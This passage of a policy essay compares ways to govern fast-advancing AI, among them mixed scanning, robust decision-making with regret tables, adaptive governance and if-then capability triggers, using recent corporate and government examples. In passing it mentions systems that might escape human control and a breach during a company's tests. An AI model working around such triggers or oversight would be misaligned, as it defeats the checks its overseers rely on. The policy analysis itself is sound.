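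American laws have so far not become stronger as AI capabilities have grown. The record score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 30 points since Newsom's veto, yet the state laws that followed are weaker than the bill he rejected. A defender of the later laws can reply that they are better informed, and that the reports they require may supply the knowledge needed for a larger change, as research did for acid rain. This route takes time, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years do not think governments have enough.

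The NSA took a much larger step without a new law. According to a Reuters report of 6 December cited by Soghoian, it had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any work that continued, including security clearances and a first look at the findings. Soghoian thinks stopping such research is unwise and won't work. The day before that report, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that other countries' laboratories are advancing too. So far, American policy has moved by small and sometimes backward steps, followed by a sudden large one in a single field. The size of a step seems to depend more on whether an event alarms a powerful agency than on any capability index.

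### Scanning widely before looking closely

Several writers have proposed methods for the quadrant of large change and low understanding, where Braybrooke and Lindblom left a gap. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed one of the earliest in *Mixed-Scanning* (1967). He imagined a weather satellite with two cameras. A wide-angle one covers the whole sky in little detail, and the other examines the areas where the first has found something suspicious. He argued that officials should likewise survey the main options roughly, make a few fundamental decisions, and work out the details of those decisions in small steps.

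Mixed scanning helps most where continuity fails, because an official who compares only nearby policies may never see a better option or a threshold further away. Suppose a safety agency has 100 hours to find a danger in one of 100 areas of AI research. A full check of an area takes 10 hours and always finds the danger if it is there, while a quick look takes half an hour. With full checks alone, the agency could cover 10 areas and would find the danger 10 percent of the time. It could instead use 50 hours to look quickly at every area and 50 hours to fully check the five most suspicious. It would then find the danger 60 percent of the time if the quick looks put the dangerous area among those five that often.

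If the danger gives no outward sign, however, the five choices are no better than random, and the chance of finding it falls to 5 percent. The method therefore needs some theory of what danger looks like, as Goodin and Waldner said trial and error does. In August, Anthropic searched its test transcripts in the same way, using a broad scan to flag some for closer review. The company ran the search only after it knew what kind of incident to look for.

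Etzioni's distinction between fundamental and small decisions is also hard to apply when people can't tell which kind they are making. Kennedy knew that going to the Moon was a fundamental decision, but a developer who gives an AI agent one more permission may not recognise that doing so is fundamental.

### Choosing without agreed forecasts

Robust decision-making addresses low understanding more directly. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to test a proposed policy against many possible futures, without first agreeing on which is most likely, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They revise the policy to deal with those failures and test it again until it does tolerably well across a wide range of futures.

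One way to compare policies is by regret, the difference between a policy's result in some future and the best result available there. The scores below are invented:

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress, survivable errors | Fast progress, a final error possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small steps | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Early preparation | 90 | 75 | 30 |
| Immediate halt | 40 | 45 | 60 |

Ordinary small steps do best if progress is slow but have a regret of 60 in the last future. The halt has a regret of 60 if progress is slow. Preparation is the most robust of the three because its regret never exceeds 30. This comparison doesn't require estimating how likely each future is. People who disagree as much as Narayanan and Yudkowsky could in principle fill in such a table together.

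They would probably disagree about the scores. If preparation scored −400 in the last future because a final error remained fairly likely, and small steps scored even worse, the halt would have the smallest maximum regret. The dispute would then be about how bad a catastrophe would be and how much preparation would help, rather than how probable the catastrophe is. Analysts can also leave out the future that actually occurs. A study of internet security limited to quantum computers might have missed the December discoveries, though its recommendation to change algorithms would still have been useful.

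Robust decision-making does not by itself increase tolerance for error. It can identify a plan that leaves a margin for mistakes, but someone must still pay for that margin in years when nothing goes wrong. The loss of France's mask stockpile shows that support for such spending can fade.

### Rules that change with the evidence

Adaptive governance began in environmental management, where officials managed forests and fisheries whose behaviour they could not predict. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, want AI rules to develop along with AI. They contrast adaptive governance with traditional regulation, which they call slow, static and limited to a few participants. Companies would still have to meet minimum safety standards, but regulators would monitor the results and revise the rules as they learned, with help from a wider range of people.

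This approach is Lindblom's method with better feedback and faster adjustment. It mainly addresses changes over time that make old rules obsolete. Reuel and Undheim point to the European computing threshold, which could become outdated and which developers could avoid by training models just below it. However, the Act lets the Commission amend the threshold, so it is more adaptable than its slow passage suggests. California's law similarly requires annual advice on whether its definitions still fit the technology.

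Faster revision helps only if evidence arrives between revisions. If a rule takes a year to show an effect and regulators change it every three months, they will have changed it four times before they can judge the original. Companies would face constant uncertainty, and safety would not improve. Reuel and Undheim acknowledge this risk, along with insufficient oversight, shallow rules and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator. Capture is a particular danger because, as they note, the companies have most of the current expertise.

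Regulators cannot adapt after an irreversible error. Adaptive governance is therefore a good approach to chatbots and workplace software, but only part of a good approach to systems that might escape human control.

### Light rules with a stated trigger

If-then commitments are meant to prepare a large response without imposing it too early. A developer promises to apply specified safeguards if a model can do some dangerous thing, or to stop until those safeguards are ready. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the case in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who disagree about when or whether a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it arrives. Officials can then prepare the response while they still have time to think it through.

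Such commitments compensate for slow feedback and slow response, provided the trigger comes early enough. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can carry out 40-hour hacking tasks, and the length of task that models can do doubles every 3.6 months. If the safeguards take six months to build, the trigger has to be set at 40 × 2^(−6/3.6), or about 13 hours. If the developer tests only every three months, a model could pass the trigger up to three months before a test detects it, so the trigger has to be set at about 7 hours. A sensible trigger will therefore look premature to anyone considering only the present model, and the developer will be under pressure to raise it.

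OpenAI has used such a trigger. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said on 1 September that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release the model widely but to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. The trigger changed what OpenAI released, but limiting public access would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during the company's own tests. A trigger therefore also has to cover testing and internal use.

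Developers and outsiders may also disagree about whether a model has reached a trigger, as Anthropic and METR did over the company's July models. A company that writes the threshold, runs the test and loses money if the model fails has an incentive to interpret an unclear result in its own favor.

Even a company that sees the trigger may abandon its promise. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that stopping alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. OpenAI's framework likewise lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Both companies have a point about competition, but acting on it makes the promises weakest when they matter most, which is when several companies reach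 a dangerous capability at about the same time.

California's law helps a little by making large developers follow the frameworks they publish, but they can still rewrite a framework if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. A legislature could prevent this by writing the trigger and the response into law and letting an independent tester decide when a model has reached the trigger. The legislature would then have to choose the threshold with the same limited understanding that led people to suggest triggers.

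A trigger also needs a response that people have prepared and are willing to carry out. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020, more than six weeks before France's lockdown. Governments had time to act, but the declaration required almost nothing specific of them, and most used those weeks poorly. By contrast, the organisations that received the NSA's warning about cryptography already had standards to implement and, in many cases, deadlines to meet.
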